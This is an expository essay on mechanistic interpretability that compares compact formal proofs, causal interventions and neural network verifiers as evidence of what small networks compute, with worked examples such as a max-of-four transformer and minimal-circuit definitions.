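# Formal Proof and Causal Experiments as Evidence for What a Neural Network Computes

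## What it takes to establish what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, and training changes those constants gradually, example by example, to improve the network's answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. A trained network can therefore do its job well without anyone, including its makers, knowing how.

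Researchers disagree about what evidence is needed to establish what a network computes. Some want a mathematical proof about the network's parameters. Others change something inside the running network and measure the effect. The disagreement is partly about evidence itself, but it also arises because researchers use the same words for claims of very different strength. It therefore helps to distinguish the claims first, using a network small enough to write out in full.

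### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Its input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, say 17, 5, 42, 9, and its task is to output the largest, here 42. Each number is one token, the unit in which a transformer takes its input. (In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one.)

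The network's weights are the constants set during training, and they stay the same for every input. This network has 8,320 weights in seven matrices. Activations are the values of the network's internal parts for a particular input, so they change from input to input.

For the input 17, 5, 42, 9, a matrix E supplies 32 numbers for each token and a matrix P supplies 32 more for each position. Their sum gives one vector per position, h₁ to h₄, and these vectors are the starting state of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every later part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in.

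Next comes the attention head, the only part of this network that moves information between positions. For the last position it computes a score for each of the four positions,

s_j = (h₄Q) · (h_jK) / √32,

and converts the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i). The larger the fraction, the more the head "attends" to that position. The head then adds the weighted sum Σ a_j h_j V O to the stream at the last position. Finally a matrix U turns the last position's vector into 64 logits, one score for each possible token, and the token with the highest logit is the answer. In one line:

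logits = Σ a_j (h_j V O U) + h₄ U.

In the formula, Q and K determine how much attention each token gets, while V, O and U determine how a token affects the logits once it gets attention. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The last term is the direct path, which carries the final token to the output without passing through the head. More broadly, a circuit is any subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. A component is any part they choose to treat as a unit, such as a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. Large models have many components. Elhage and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which has 96 layers and alternates attention with blocks of neurons that the toy network lacks.

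A network of this shape might find a maximum by attending to the largest token and copying it, an account we can call "attend and copy". If the score s_j rises by c for each unit of a token's size, then 42 gets e^(25c) times as much attention as 17, which is practically all of it when c is near one. This account is still a guess about the weights, and the first difficulty is saying what would establish it.

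### Four claims of different strength

Being able to read the largest number off the head's output would be a start, but it would show only that the two are correlated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. The four claims below all go beyond association, and they also differ in logical form.

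| Claim | Logical form | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| A component matters to a behaviour | On average over sampled inputs, replacing the component's activation lowers the score | Overwriting the head's output lowers accuracy |
| A circuit suffices for a behaviour | There exists a circuit of limited size that, with everything else fixed, matches the network on the stated inputs | The head gives the network's answers without the direct path |
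| The network carries out algorithm A | There exists a mapping from activations to A's variables under which network and algorithm agree, for all inputs and all swaps of values | Attend and copy |
| The network never does X on a domain | For all inputs in the domain, the output is not X | The answer is never smaller than the last number in the list |

The top row is the easiest to support. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard measure for a single input, the indirect effect. This is the value of some output metric on a normal run, minus its value on a run in which the researcher has set the component to a different value. Barez and colleagues average this difference over inputs drawn from the behaviour under study. The average can hide effects that cancel out. A component that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the other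 half has an average effect of zero, even though it affects the output on every input.

Without a size limit, a claim of sufficiency is empty, because the whole network is a sufficient circuit for everything it does, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) observe in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They also distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global ones, which match it on all possible inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an intermediate version, in which the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's at every point in a continuous region around chosen inputs. Barez and colleagues' sufficiency score, by contrast, is a ratio of two averages. All of these are called faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit matches what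 the network does, so readers need to check which measure a paper uses. The order of the quantifiers also matters. "There is one circuit that works for every input" is a far stronger claim than "for every input there is some circuit that works", and researchers publish circuits of both sorts.

A claim that a network carries out a named algorithm is a claim about the network's intermediate steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split an algorithmic explanation into a circuit and a mapping τ that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. They call τ consistent if running part of the network and then translating the result always gives the same values as translating first and then running the matching part of the algorithm.

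Attend and copy has one intermediate variable, the largest number m, and the natural place to look for it is the head's output. A direct test is to take the head's output from a run on 3, 60, 8, 11 and insert it into a run on 17, 5, 42, 9. Setting m to 60 makes the algorithm return 60, so the network should also answer 60. Making matching swaps in the algorithm and the network is called an interchange intervention, and it tests for a relation called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds that the claim holds only relative to a particular alignment between variables and activations, and that in practice researchers report a graded score, the proportion of swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

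The bottom row concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Formal verification addresses this problem, which Hadad and colleagues state as two conditions, one specifying the inputs of interest and the other describing the unsafe outputs. The property fails if even one input of interest produces an unsafe output. Passing tests cannot establish the property unless the tests cover all the inputs of interest, which is why Barez and colleagues list the absence of a capability among the things that behavioural testing cannot confirm.

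An exact match with an algorithm on every input would also establish the claim in the bottom row, provided that the algorithm never does X, but a match on 95 per cent of swaps would not. Establishing that claim does not show that the network matches any particular algorithm, because a network can avoid X across a whole domain for reasons nobody has worked out.

### What a proof and an intervention leave open

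In this setting, a proof is a chain of checkable steps from a network's weights to a statement about its behaviour over a whole domain. Gross and colleagues build theirs from a calculation that takes the weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this architecture, b cannot exceed the true average score. This makes b a guaranteed lower bound on that score. A sceptic who accepts every step can still doubt whether the bound is high enough to be of interest, since "accuracy is at least zero" is also a theorem. They can also doubt whether the formal statement captures what people care about, and whether anything similar holds outside the domain. Theorems concern real numbers but computers round, so Gross and colleagues have to deal with that gap separately.

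An intervention is an experiment in which the researcher sets one or more activations in a running network to chosen values, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records the change in output. In an ablation, the replacement is zero, an average or some other fixed value; in activation patching, it comes from a run on a different input. The result holds for the inputs and replacements the researcher tried, and may not generalise beyond them. A replacement such as zero may also be a value that the component never takes in ordinary use, in which case the damage results from the unusual value. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's refusals. If editing a layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that editing there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new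 kind of attack.

### Sixteen million inputs, and then too many

With 64 possible tokens and four positions, the toy network has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them. This is a brute-force proof that gives the exact accuracy and settles every claim of the form "never does X" on this domain. Gross and colleagues chose four positions because that was the longest list they could feasibly check this way. A fifth position would bring the number of inputs to more than a billion.

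Sampling takes much less work but establishes much less. If somebody tests 1,000 random inputs and finds no error, the usual 95 per cent confidence bound still allows an error rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or about 50,000 wrong answers among the sixteen million possible inputs.

Both kinds of evidence can bear on the same claim, such as that the head matters. An experimenter would ablate the head on a sample of inputs and measure the drop in accuracy. For this network, counting gives a limit on accuracy over all possible inputs. Only the head carries information between positions, so once a constant replaces its output, the answer can depend only on the last number, q. Answering q is right for (q+1)³ of the possible inputs that end in q. Answering any larger number is right for at most 64³ − 63³ = 12,097 of them, the figure for 63. Taking the better option for each q and adding up gives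 4,528,525 correct answers, 27 per cent of the total. No choice of constant can beat that, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the replacement value is a natural one. The argument works because this network has a single route between positions, whereas large models have many.

Even the full table of sixteen million answers doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. A procedure that compares the numbers in pairs and then compares the two winners gives the same outputs as attend and copy on every input. Telling them apart requires looking inside the network. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while substituting internal activations from another, so there are about 281 trillion possible pairs of inputs, even for a network that runs easily on a laptop.

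Exhaustive checking is infeasible for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of just twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers have responded in three ways. Advocates of proof still aim to cover every input, but try to shorten the work by using knowledge of the mechanism to rule out whole families of inputs at once, as Gross and colleagues do for the toy network. Advocates of causal experiments settle for a sample of inputs to get evidence about the internals of models that people actually use. A third group gives up the guarantee but still reasons from the weights. They deduce a best guess at how a network behaves, called a mechanistic estimate, without running samples or proving a bound. Gross and colleagues suggest moving in this direction, towards "typical-case heuristic guarantees", to avoid the errors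 that accumulate when a proof makes worst-case assumptions at every step.

The three camps disagree about identifiability, which is whether the evidence fits only one explanation. They also disagree about which inputs and which system the evidence covers, how many resources it takes to produce as networks grow, and how much of it a safety case needs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

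## The case for proof: turning an interpretation into a guaranteed bound

Gross and colleagues call a proof of a network's performance compact if it is much shorter than checking every input. They chose the max-of-four task because it was the simplest setting for testing whether such proofs are possible.

Jason Gross, who led the project, first wanted guarantees for their own sake. He told Filan (2025) in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that guarantees had turned out to be very hard to get and that he now sees the proofs mainly as a way to grade interpretations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability work, also treats proofs this way. Researchers can try to turn any explanation into a proof, whatever method produced it. A higher guaranteed score indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Gross hopes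 this grade will be hard to game, even for an AI system trained to produce explanations.

### From an explanation to a theorem

Every theorem in the max-of-four study has the same form:

s̄ = E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

In this formula, t is an input, l is the correct answer, M is the network, f scores its output, and E averages the score over the domain. Gross and colleagues give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and they treat all sixteen million inputs as equally likely, so s̄ is the network's accuracy. Any other precisely defined score would also fit the template.

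Gross and colleagues use C for the program that computes b from the weights, and Q for the general argument that b never exceeds the true score. They write Q once, on paper, and run C on each network. Q is short compared with even a list of the weights, so they measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in C. They don't count the time spent finding the proof.

The interpretation guides the design of C, but Q has to hold even for networks that the interpretation doesn't fit. A mistaken interpretation therefore weakens the bound b but doesn't make the theorem false.

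The guarantee comes from what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This method sets the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out to whatever values would hurt performance most, rather than to zeros or averages. If the network still gives the right answer with those values, it must also give it with the real ones.

We can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without interpreting the network. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy, and checking none proves only that accuracy is at least zero. Checking half the inputs and counting the rest as errors gives a lower bound of about half the network's accuracy for half the computation. An interpretation helps only if it leads to a tighter bound for the same computation, or the same bound for less.

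### What each piece of understanding saves

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on the task from different random starting points. The networks' average accuracy was 0.9992. The researchers measured the three paths by which a token can affect the logits: the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path. Because there are only 64 tokens, multiplying out the matrices on each path gives a 64-by-64 table of numbers.

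The QK and OV tables quantify the "attend and copy" interpretation. In the QK table, attention depends almost entirely on the size of the attended token. Each extra unit adds about 1.24 to the attention score, so a token gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a token one unit smaller. In the OV table, attending to a token raises its own logit the most, except for tokens below about 7, and the largest number in a list is rarely that small. The direct path and the position-dependent parts of the other two paths contribute little.

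The team used these findings to build 102 proof strategies. One is brute force, one is "cubic" and 100 are "sub-cubic". The last two terms describe how fast the computation grows with vocabulary size.

The cubic proof saves work by using a fact about averages. On the input 17, 5, 42, 9, the head contributes a fraction N/D to the score of a wrong answer, say 17, minus the score of 42. D is the sum of exp(s_j) over the four tokens, and N is the same sum with each term multiplied by its token's effect on that difference. If we ignore position, N and D are each halfway between their values on the inputs 17, 17, 42, 9 and 5, 5, 42, 9, so N/D lies between its values on those two inputs. The direct path adds the same amount on all three inputs because they end in the same token. So if 42 beats 17 on both inputs with repeats, it also beats 17 on 17, 5, 42, 9.

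C therefore only has to check inputs made up of the largest token, the last token and copies of at most one other. There are on the order of 64³, or 262,144, such combinations, and C can look up most of what it needs in the tables instead of running the network. Position has a slight effect, so C assumes the least favourable order. This reduces the computation from about 2⁴⁷ operations to about 2²⁵, a factor of about four million, while still guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0.9531.

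Gross told Filan that the first big saving in computation requires knowing only that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as error. The saving grows with the length of the list. For lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

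Filan objected that average accuracy is an odd thing to guarantee if the worry is a rare disaster. Gross replied that C already divides the inputs into cases and bounds each separately, so a researcher could give dangerous cases more weight, or require that there be none, without changing the method. He added that the bounds might then be much worse. The max-of-four figures suggest how much worse, since with a guarantee of 0.9531 the proof can't rule out errors on about 787,000 inputs, while the networks actually get about 13,000 wrong. To establish a claim of the form "never does X", a proof would have to rule out X on every input.

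To use less than cubic compute, C can no longer check every combination of three tokens, so the proof must rely more on the interpretation. Attention falls off so steeply that a token a few units below the maximum has almost no influence. In the network that the team studied most closely, a smaller token's strongest push toward a wrong answer is typically about 13 logits when it is one below the maximum, but only 0.3 when it is four below. The right answer typically leads by at least 7 logits. C can therefore group the smaller tokens and assume that each has the worst effect of any in the group. It starts by counting about 7 per cent of inputs as errors because they have a second number too close to the maximum.

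Another economy is to find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add the results. This can go badly wrong when two parts depend on the same token, and the "mean+diff" trick is a repair. Suppose that the right answer's lead is f + g, and that both depend on a variable y, which can be A or B:

- f is 0 when y is A and 10 when y is B.
- g is 10 when y is A and 0 when y is B, plus or minus 1 depending on another variable, z.

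The lead is always 10 plus or minus 1, so its true minimum is 9. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 and −1, a total of −1, so C can't certify the answer. This total is too low because f is smallest when y is A, but g is smallest when y is B. We can fix this by splitting g into its average over z, which is 10 or 0, and a remainder of plus or minus 1. The average plus f is 10 for either value of y, and the smallest remainder is −1, so the bound is 9, the true minimum.

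In the general version, f can also depend on a further variable x, and C still never has to check every combination of x, y and z. The inequality holds for any f and g, but it helps only if g varies little with z. For max-of-four, C averages over the last token because attention hardly depends on that token. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with almost no extra computation.

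| Proof | What it uses about the mechanism | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | Three separate paths; position hardly matters | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | Also: much smaller tokens get almost no attention | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with mean+diff | Also: attention hardly depends on the last token | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
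| Low-rank QK | Also: one pattern, token size, dominates the QK table | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK | The same, without multiplying out the QK matrices | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The returns diminish quickly. Moving from the cubic proof to the best sub-cubic one cuts the computation by a factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a quarter. The proofs in the last two rows save no further computation in a network this small, though their work on the QK circuit would grow more slowly in a larger one.

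### Counting what an explanation leaves out

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is Gross and colleagues' attempt to measure understanding. It counts the numbers that C has to take from the network case by case because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ inputs, which leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained. The cubic proof needs three 64 by 64 tables and two small ones for position, or 12,800 numbers, close to 2¹⁴. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer numbers unexplained.

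They also tend to have worse bounds, which is awkward if a good bound is supposed to indicate good understanding. Gross and colleagues compare this to lossy compression. An explanation that replaces a whole table with a single pattern discards the details, so the proof has to allow for their worst possible effect.

A fair comparison of bounds uses proofs of the same length. In the QK table, the pattern for token size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, though the ratio varies among the 151 networks. When C keeps only the dominant pattern, networks with a higher ratio tend to get higher bounds, so a more faithful simplification tends to give a tighter guarantee. Even in the family of proofs that shows this most clearly, the ratio accounts for only 41 per cent of the variation in the bound, and for lists of twenty numbers it accounts for 22 per cent. Whether a high bound confirms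 the explanation behind it is a question of identifiability.

### How small errors add up to an empty bound

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is noise. The QK table is the product of four matrices: the token vectors, Q, K and the token vectors again. Multiplying them is practical for 64 tokens, but a proof whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights can't include that multiplication. Gross and colleagues therefore split each matrix into its strongest patterns, which C can handle exactly, and a small remainder that looks random. They then need a bound on the size of the product of the four remainders.

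In the most closely studied network, the remainders have very little effect. They change the difference between two tokens' scores by at most 1.85, or 0.33 after the formula's division by √32, whereas a one-unit difference in token size changes it by about 1.2. The table below shows what C can guarantee about the same quantity using methods that take progressively less computation.

| Method | Limit on the change in score difference |
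|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply out some, then assume the worst for one product | 5.67 |
| Assume the worst at each multiplication in turn | 97 |
| Multiply together one overall measure of size for each matrix | 2,732 |

After division by √32, a limit of 97 becomes about 17, which is equivalent to a difference of 14 units in token size. C must then cover the case where the head pays as much attention to token 28 as to token 42. A limit of 2,732 is far larger than the effect of the entire token range from 0 to 63, so the guarantee is worthless.

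The reason is that worst-case reasoning ignores signs. If 32 numbers are each +1 or −1 at random, most of them cancel and their sum is usually within about 6 of zero, but in the worst case it is 32. A bound that assumes no cancellation at one multiplication is several times too large, and the excess compounds when the next multiplication starts from that bound. This can happen even when the interpretation of the network is correct. The individual errors are small, and so is their actual combined effect, but C can't use the first fact to establish the second without a lot of computation.

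An experimenter would not worry about noise of this kind. Gross told Filan that replacing the QK circuit with its dominant pattern probably *improves* the network's performance. But a prover has to rule out everything the leftover parts might do. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows and also having to show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison that can kill in tiny doses.

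More understanding might help in some cases. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random ones, the largest score difference was typically about 1.31, compared with 1.85 with the real entries, so the noise has a little structure that they had missed. But they suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why errors fail to compound, in which case better interpretability won't remove the problem.

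Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Gross said in the interview that he had met no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, and he has advised projects that try to retrain networks to suppress the noise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the max-of-four study, is less hopeful. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term, and ARC works instead on estimates without guarantees.

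### A failed proof that exposed a wrong explanation

Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about how the networks find a maximum. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) has a better claim to discovery. It examines small networks that combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network takes two of these rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the single one that has the same effect as carrying out both. The 120 rearrangements, together with the rule for combining them, form the group S₅.

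Such a network has only 14,400 possible inputs, so testing them all gives its accuracy without a clever proof. Wu and colleagues wanted to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had studied the same kind of network and published different accounts of its algorithm.

Their own account concerns the network's single layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neurons fall into blocks, each corresponding to a small set of vectors that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. In the main example there are five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and a complete block has one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Adding up the contributions of all the pairs gives each candidate answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer. The right answer must then lead by the same margin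 for all 14,400 pairs of x and y, so a single run of the network is enough to find the margin.

No trained network fits this description perfectly, so Wu and colleagues' program constructs an idealised network that does, finds its margin with one run, and calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. An input counts as correct if the margin is larger than that possible difference. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

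The team trained 100 networks. The bound was close to 100 per cent for roughly half of them and zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a zero bound did not work the way the explanation describes. In some, a vector that should be the same throughout a block varied from neuron to neuron. Those networks also had larger weights and a worse training score, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some of the pairs had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7 per cent.

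All 100 networks fitted the two earlier teams' descriptions, so those descriptions could not have revealed the difference. Wu and colleagues discovered it when an attempted proof failed. But a failed proof does not always refute an explanation. They also wrote a program based on one of the earlier explanations, and its bound was zero for every network, even though they regard that explanation as partly right. They acknowledge that some of the program's worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

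### Neurons as slices of an integral

The max-of-four network has no neurons, so C can multiply its matrices together in advance. This shortcut fails when ReLU neurons sit between two matrices, because each neuron switches on or off depending on the input. The number of on-off combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled this problem in networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm, in which the network represents numbers as angles around a circle. But they either treated the neurons as a black box or listed what the neurons do for every possible input, and Yip and colleagues point out that such a list is no shorter than what it describes.

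They argue that the neurons carry out numerical integration, which commonly estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles and adding up their areas. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total approximates an integral around a full circle. Such an integral has the same value wherever on the circle one starts. Gross explained to Filan that this symmetry lets a proof handle all the possible answers at once, because it then only has to check that one approximate integral is positive. For this part of the network, the work grows roughly with the sum of the number of weights and the number of inputs, whereas in brute force it grows with their product.

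That is close to the least work possible, since any proof has to process the weights and the inputs at least once. But the bounds are poor. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and in the trained network the errors largely cancel. Gross says that nobody understands why the network's particular rectangles make the errors cancel so well, so the proof has to assume that they add up. The QK matrices pose the same difficulty, but here finding a specific missing fact could improve the bound.

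### How far the method has moved beyond toy networks

Each of these proofs required people to work out an argument by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and proposes a general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations at many layers from one short list of active "features". Researchers often hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. If the crosscoder were perfect, we could calculate the model's performance directly from the crosscoder's features. Because it is imperfect, the proof must also bound how much its errors could change the result.

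The argument goes layer by layer. Let ε_l be a limit on the distance between the model's real activations at layer l and the crosscoder's version of them. Then

ε_l = K_l · ε_(l−1) + (new error at layer l),

where K_l is the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two sets of activations. The multiplication by K_l is the familiar trouble. If each of ten layers could triple a distance, an error at the first layer could grow almost 60,000-fold by the end.

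Part of the new error at each layer arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the simplest version of the proof counts only the strongest feature for each neuron. In crosscoders trained in the usual way on a small language model that writes simple stories, that feature accounted for about 30 per cent of the total effect on a neuron, on average. Adding a penalty during training raised its share to 80 per cent but also increased reconstruction error by 20 per cent. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia language models across three orders of magnitude in size.

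These measurements are useful, but they aren't proofs about language models. The penalty makes the crosscoders better suited to proof. Even so, the method yields a non-trivial bound within a single layer of neurons but only a trivial one for the whole model. The paper acknowledges this, and says that a crosscoder alone was never expected to explain enough for a stronger result.

Automation would also help with only one of the two obstacles. It would save researchers a lot of work in writing the proofs, but the bounds would stay loose unless it also found ways to show that errors cancel using less computation. Gross said in 2025 that, judged strictly by compact proofs, "the mech interp that everyone's doing is horrible", although he thinks the field has done decently at the different aim of discovering meaningful structure. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described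 compact proofs as limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

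## The case for verified circuits: asking a solver to check every input in a domain

People had to design each compact proof by hand. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to construct a proof automatically for whatever network and property a researcher gives it. Engineers have mostly used verifiers to show that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer, but they can also use them to check whether a circuit matches the network it came from.

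### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden output, and searches for an allowed input that produces that output. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time and returns "unknown".

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of the annual contest for neural network verification tools. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, earns nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply its counterexample, because anyone can check it by running the network.

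A tiny network illustrates the main techniques. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output y is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose any output above 1.5 is forbidden.

An exact method checks the neurons' on-off patterns one at a time. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can determine whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output. In our example, y = x when only the first neuron is on and y = −x when only the second is on. Neither can exceed 1, and the other two patterns occur only at x = 0, so the property holds. The method works for any piecewise-linear network, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Hadad and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

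Bound propagation avoids listing the patterns by calculating limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. In the simplest version, each of the two neurons lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to exclude 1.5, because it ignores that both neurons can't be at their maximum together. A better version writes each neuron's limit in terms of x. On this region, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two limits, x cancels and y is at most 1.

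Even these limits are often too loose in larger networks, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and calculates tighter limits for each. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines this splitting with linear limits and adds an exact solver for smaller networks.

### Why a claim of impossibility needs a proof

Some claims about circuits rule out a failure entirely, such as the claim that a circuit can't produce the wrong quotation mark on any prompt in a set, or that a repair can't alter any other behaviour on a domain. Tests can't establish such a claim unless they cover the whole domain, even if they search for failures. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that an adversarial attack, which looks for the most damaging input it can find, can't rule out a worse one.

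Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, describes a plausible explanation of a circuit that matched it on every example in the dataset but was wrong. The explanation was a short program meant to describe how the circuit keeps track of quotation marks. Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit and used a solver to compare the program with this imitation. The solver found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program output a double quotation mark while the circuit and its imitation output a single one. A similar program for counting brackets passed the same check.

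I think the logic behind verified circuits is hard to dispute, but it supports less than it might seem to. On a small finite domain, brute force can also check every input, without a special solver. And a verifier excludes only the outputs that somebody has defined, so it cannot yet check a property like "never gives harmful advice".

### Checking a circuit against its own network

Hadad and colleagues' standard of faithfulness, a match within a tolerance δ throughout a region Z, gives a verifier a precise property to check. They set every component outside the circuit C to a fixed value α, usually zero. If f_G(z) is the full network's output on input z, and f_C(z | C̄ = α) is the circuit's, then the circuit is input-robust when

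‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Z contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel.

A verifier normally checks one network, but this property compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore copy the circuit, stack the copy with the full network and feed the same input to both. This forms one larger network with two sets of outputs, and the verifier checks whether any input in the domain makes the two sets differ by more than δ. They call this a siamese encoding.

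Their second property concerns the replacement values, since a circuit that works with zeros may fail with others. A patching-robust circuit has to work with any values that the outside components can actually take together on inputs in the region:

‖f_C(x_j | C̄ = α) − f_G(x_j)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H_C̄(Z) and every chosen image x_j.

H_C̄(Z) is the set of combinations of activations that the components outside the circuit can take when the network runs on inputs in the region Z. The circuit's own input stays fixed while these replacement activations vary. In the stacked network, the full copy runs on a second input z, and extra connections carry the activations of its non-circuit components into the circuit copy. By letting z range over Z, the verifier covers infinitely many activation patches at once. Pessimal ablation also assumes the worst replacement, but this method considers only replacements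 that the network can produce on inputs in Z.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

The whole network passes both tests, so the aim is to find a small circuit that also passes them. Hadad and colleagues' basic algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still passes.

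Whether the result is "minimal" depends on the definition. Hadad and colleagues compare four definitions on a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. It uses the XOR operation, written ⊕, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The network has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ v₆. Equal terms cancel, leaving x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if its components also combine to give x₂ on all four possible inputs.

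| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks it | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network meets only the weakest standard, because v₆ does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too.) In the second row, no single component can be removed, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. In the third row, neither v₂ nor v₄ works alone, but v₁ is a smaller circuit that also works.

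Removing one component at a time can leave a circuit that is larger than necessary. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the algorithm keeps all three, even though the last term alone gives the same output.

The problem here is that x alone is faithful but x + ReLU(x) is not. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes can never make it fail. With a monotonic test, a single pass of the algorithm always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, it would have a component that the smaller one lacks. When the algorithm considered removing that component, the rest of the circuit still included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, the rest would have passed the test, so the algorithm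 would have removed the component.

Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a test that combines their two properties. The circuit must match the network on every input in Z while the components outside it take any values reachable from a region Z′ that includes Z. Adding a component to the circuit gives that component its true value, which was already one of the replacements under which the smaller circuit had to match the network, so the larger circuit adds no new cases to the test.

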